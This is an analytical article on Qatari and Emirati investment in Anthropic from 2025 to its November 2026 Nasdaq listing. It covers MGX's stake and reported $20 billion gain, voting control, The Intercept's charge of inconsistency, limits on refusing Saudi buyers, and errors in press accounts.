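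Anthropic appears to have said nothing in public about Saudi investors since the message leaked. In the published extracts, Amodei mentioned Saudi Arabia only as a place where rivals were willing to train their models. Semafor's June 2026 account of Gulf investors in AI listed Qatari and Emirati funds as backers of Anthropic, but listed Saudi Arabia's Humain as a backer only of xAI. This is consistent with Anthropic still refusing Saudi investment, but also with Saudi investors not being interested. Anthropic may soon be unable to keep them out, because it has applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq, where a Saudi fund could ordinarily buy them without asking the company.

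## Qatari and Emirati investment in Anthropic since 2025

Anthropic announced the first money it had raised from a Gulf state fund on 2 September 2025, six weeks after Amodei told staff that the company would seek it. Gulf investors joined two more private funding rounds, and an Emirati firm bought more shares when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. These were mostly primary investments, so Anthropic received the money, whereas the $500 million that Mubadala's ATIC spent in 2024 went to the FTX estate.

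| Date | Total raised from all investors | Valuation | Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | MGX (Abu Dhabi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | "Significant" investor | Not named |
| February 2026, Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | "Significant" investor | One of five co-leads |
| May 2026, Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | Took part, but Anthropic's announcement omitted it | "Significant" investor |
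| November 2026, stock-market listing | About $81 billion | $1.5 trillion | No reported purchase | Bought more shares |

### What the Gulf funds put in

The totals in the table cover dozens of investors, and neither Gulf fund appears to have published how much it invested. QIA (2025) gave the size of the September round but not the amount it had paid, and Anthropic (2025) listed QIA among significant investors without giving amounts.

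The only reported figure is for MGX's investment. Two days before Anthropic announced the February round, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) cited unnamed people who put the planned investment at "hundreds of millions of dollars". That would be at most 3% of the final $30 billion. MGX may have ended up investing more, because the talks were still going on and Bloomberg's sources expected a round of a little over $20 billion.

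A co-lead of the February round could have supplied only a few per cent of the total. In a small funding round, the lead investor usually negotiates the price and supplies much of the money, but for this round Anthropic (2026) named two leads, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue, and five co-leads.

In May, Anthropic (2026) moved MGX down to the list of significant investors and did not mention QIA. According to Darasha, the Qatari fund also invested, increasing its stake. QIA presumably put in less than the investors Anthropic named. The $65 billion total included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, so $50 billion was new money.

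### The listing and the size of MGX's stake

MGX added to its stake in Anthropic's listing, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it first proposed, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion* (2026). It arranged a further $26 billion through a private placement, a sale to selected investors alongside the public one. Existing shareholders planned to sell only about 3% of the shares on offer, so most of what MGX paid would have gone to Anthropic.

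The shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at that price, which is the profit it would have made, before any costs, by selling its whole stake. Amodei had told staff that enriching Gulf rulers was a real downside of taking their money, and the gain is a rough indication of how large that downside has become.

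MGX's $20 billion gain also gives the first good indication of how much of Anthropic it owns. The closing price valued Anthropic at about $1.76 trillion, so the gain alone equals about 1.1% of the company. MGX's stake must be larger than that, because its shares were worth the gain plus what it had paid for them. 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026) ranks MGX among Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding strategic shareholders and the founders. Its stake was still far smaller than those of Amazon and Google, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) took from an amended prospectus.

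A gain of $20 billion is hard to reconcile with the "hundreds of millions" reported in February. After adjusting for the new shares Anthropic issued in between, an investor who bought in the February round had roughly quadrupled its money by the first day of trading, so an investment of $900 million would have gained less than $3 billion. Shares from the May round had gained only about 70%, so MGX would have needed to buy some $25 billion of them to make up the difference. Either it invested far more in February than Bloomberg's sources expected, or it already owned cheaper shares.

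Varghese supports the second explanation, reporting that MGX already held a stake when it co-led the February round. That stake may have come from the FTX sale. UAE Perspectives' *MGX Co-Leads $30 Billion Anthropic Funding Round* (2026) presented MGX's investment as building on Mubadala's 2024 investment, and shares that cost $500 million then could alone have produced a gain of about this size. But no source reports that Mubadala passed ATIC's shares to MGX, which could also have bought shares from employees or other early investors.

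The $30 a share that ATIC paid can't be compared directly with the $83 listing price, because Anthropic must have split its shares in between, giving each holder many new shares for every old one. FTX's figures imply that Anthropic had about 570 million shares in early 2024, and the listing price implies about 18 billion. The funding rounds can't account for an increase of that size.

### Who controls MGX

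Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, because it wanted an investment vehicle dedicated to AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Mubadala and G42 were the founding partners when MGX launched in 2024.

Sheikh Tahnoun, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs both MGX and G42. He seems to take an active part in MGX, since Semafor published an official photograph of him chairing an MGX board meeting on 25 May 2026, three days before Anthropic announced its $65 billion round.

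MGX also invests for others, and Varghese reported that its first fund had closed with $49 billion in commitments. If that fund holds some of the Anthropic shares, part of the $20 billion gain belongs to the fund's other investors, although MGX still chooses the investments.

### Whether the investment is purely financial

Amodei had promised staff a "purely financial" investment. MGX's stake appears to fit that description in terms of formal power, because the founders' company and the trust together control Anthropic. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders will stay in charge more or less indefinitely and can overrule the trust with the employees' support.

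The remaining votes belong mainly to Class A shares, the kind that Anthropic sold to the public. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that its strategic business partners are the main holders of Class N shares, which generally have no votes. If all of MGX's shares are Class A, a stake of 1% to 2% gives it about 1% of the votes. In February EnterpriseAM raised the possibility of MGX getting seats on the boards of the AI companies it backs, but there is no report that it has one at Anthropic.

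MGX's other investments suggest that it wants to give the Emirati government a place in the AI industry as well as a financial return. It backs OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, and its founding partner G42 is helping to lead the Emirati branch, Stargate UAE. In France, MGX plans to develop up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity with the state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI company Mistral, which will have priority access to that capacity.

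Anthropic does not seem to have made a comparable deal. The computing contracts it listed in May 2026 were with Amazon, with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and with SpaceX. None was with a Gulf company, which is consistent with Amodei's refusal to build data centres in the region. (MGX owns shares in SpaceX too, so it profits a little when Anthropic rents computing power there.)

Amodei was more worried about investors who might hint at future investment, and MGX has become the kind of repeat investor he described, returning in May and again in November. But Anthropic has had little reason to fear losing MGX. Bloomberg reported that investors ordered close to seven times as many shares as the listing offered. With that many willing buyers, Anthropic loses very little by refusing a request from a small shareholder. This could change if enthusiasm for AI shares fades while Anthropic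 still has hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power to pay for.

A more likely test would come from G42, whose staff appear to have access to Claude, according to The Intercept. If Anthropic found that G42 was using Claude for surveillance, enforcing its rules would mean cutting off a company whose chairman also chairs one of Anthropic's larger shareholders. No such dispute has been reported.

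Another difficulty is that MGX also owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI, so it could learn confidential information about three rivals. Anthropic's listing has reduced this risk, because the company must now publish its accounts and US rules generally forbid listed companies from giving important information only to favoured shareholders.

### The Intercept's criticism

In June 2026 The Intercept accused Anthropic of a double standard. In a policy paper the previous month, Anthropic had argued that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI" and had condemned the Chinese Communist Party for using AI to censor and repress people. The Intercept countered that Anthropic was partly owned by a monarchy that outlaws political parties and a free press and can punish speech that damages "national unity" with life imprisonment or death.

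It also quoted the US State Department, whose human-rights report for 2024 described credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention and repression of people abroad by the UAE. This is awkward for Anthropic, which can hardly dismiss the evidence as the view of hostile activists when its own paper addressed the same government's fears about authoritarian states.

Anthropic and G42 declined to comment, and MGX did not respond. A few days earlier, MGX had said in a social media post quoted by The National (2026) that it was excited to support Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research", which closely followed the wording of Anthropic's announcement.

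The Intercept wrote that Anthropic seldom acknowledged the stake in public. This is a little unfair, because Anthropic named MGX in both of its 2026 funding announcements. But it apparently hasn't explained in public how it reconciles such investors with its views on authoritarian AI, and it passed up an obvious chance to do so when it declined to comment.

The Intercept conceded that MGX's stake was probably small and its influence limited, because MGX had invested late. MGX's reported gain now makes the claim about size look doubtful. The stake is a little over 1% of the company, but it is worth more than $20 billion. The concession about influence still holds, and the article did not identify any decision at Anthropic that MGX had affected. Its evidence supports a charge of inconsistency much better than a charge of Emirati control.

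If anything, The Intercept understated the inconsistency by discussing only Abu Dhabi. Qatar is also a monarchy that Freedom House classes as "not free", and its state fund had by then invested in three rounds.

### Refusing a buyer after the listing

While Anthropic was private, it could choose who bought its new shares, and the FTX contract provided for its consent before existing shares were transferred. It probably kept some of this power during the listing. The banks that manage a public offering decide which investors get shares, usually in consultation with the company, and they had too many orders to satisfy most bidders. Anthropic could presumably have asked them to leave MGX out.

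That power ended for ordinary trading on 19 November. Anyone with a suitable broker can now buy Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq, where the seller doesn't learn who the buyer is and the company has no say. Investors who bought before a listing usually promise not to sell for some months, but after that they can sell on the exchange too. CFIUS can still review some foreign purchases of shares in listed companies, but it normally wouldn't review a small holding here either. If Anthropic still has a rule against Saudi shareholders, it can apply it only to shares it sells itself.

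The public should at least find it easier to see who owns the company. US rules require anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose it, and large investment managers to report their holdings of US-listed shares every quarter. Saudi Arabia's PIF files these quarterly reports, so any direct holding in Anthropic at the end of December 2026 should become public by mid-February 2027. Shares held through another manager's fund would not appear under PIF's name.

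No known public record names a Saudi investor as an Anthropic shareholder. But Humain, the AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's PIF, invested $3 billion in xAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals.

### Errors in accounts from 2025 and 2026

Two mistakes recur in accounts of these investments, and both come from forgetting who bought FTX's shares.

Semafor wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had once refused all money from the Gulf and later gave in, but CNBC had reported only a refusal of Saudi money. Bloomberg was more accurate in writing that Anthropic had "previously ignored" Gulf state money. That fairly describes the company's own fundraising but overlooks ATIC's purchase.

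The second mistake is calling QIA Anthropic's first Gulf investor. ATIC had signed for its shares almost 18 months before QIA invested, and the press reported it at the time. EnterpriseAM nevertheless wrote in February 2026 that QIA had been the company's only known Middle Eastern backer until MGX arrived. ATIC may have sold its shares since, but it still invested before QIA. UAE Perspectives mentioned the 2024 purchase but called it an investment "into Anthropic", which suggests that the company received the money. QIA does appear to have been the first Gulf state fund that Anthropic publicly named as a buyer of new shares.
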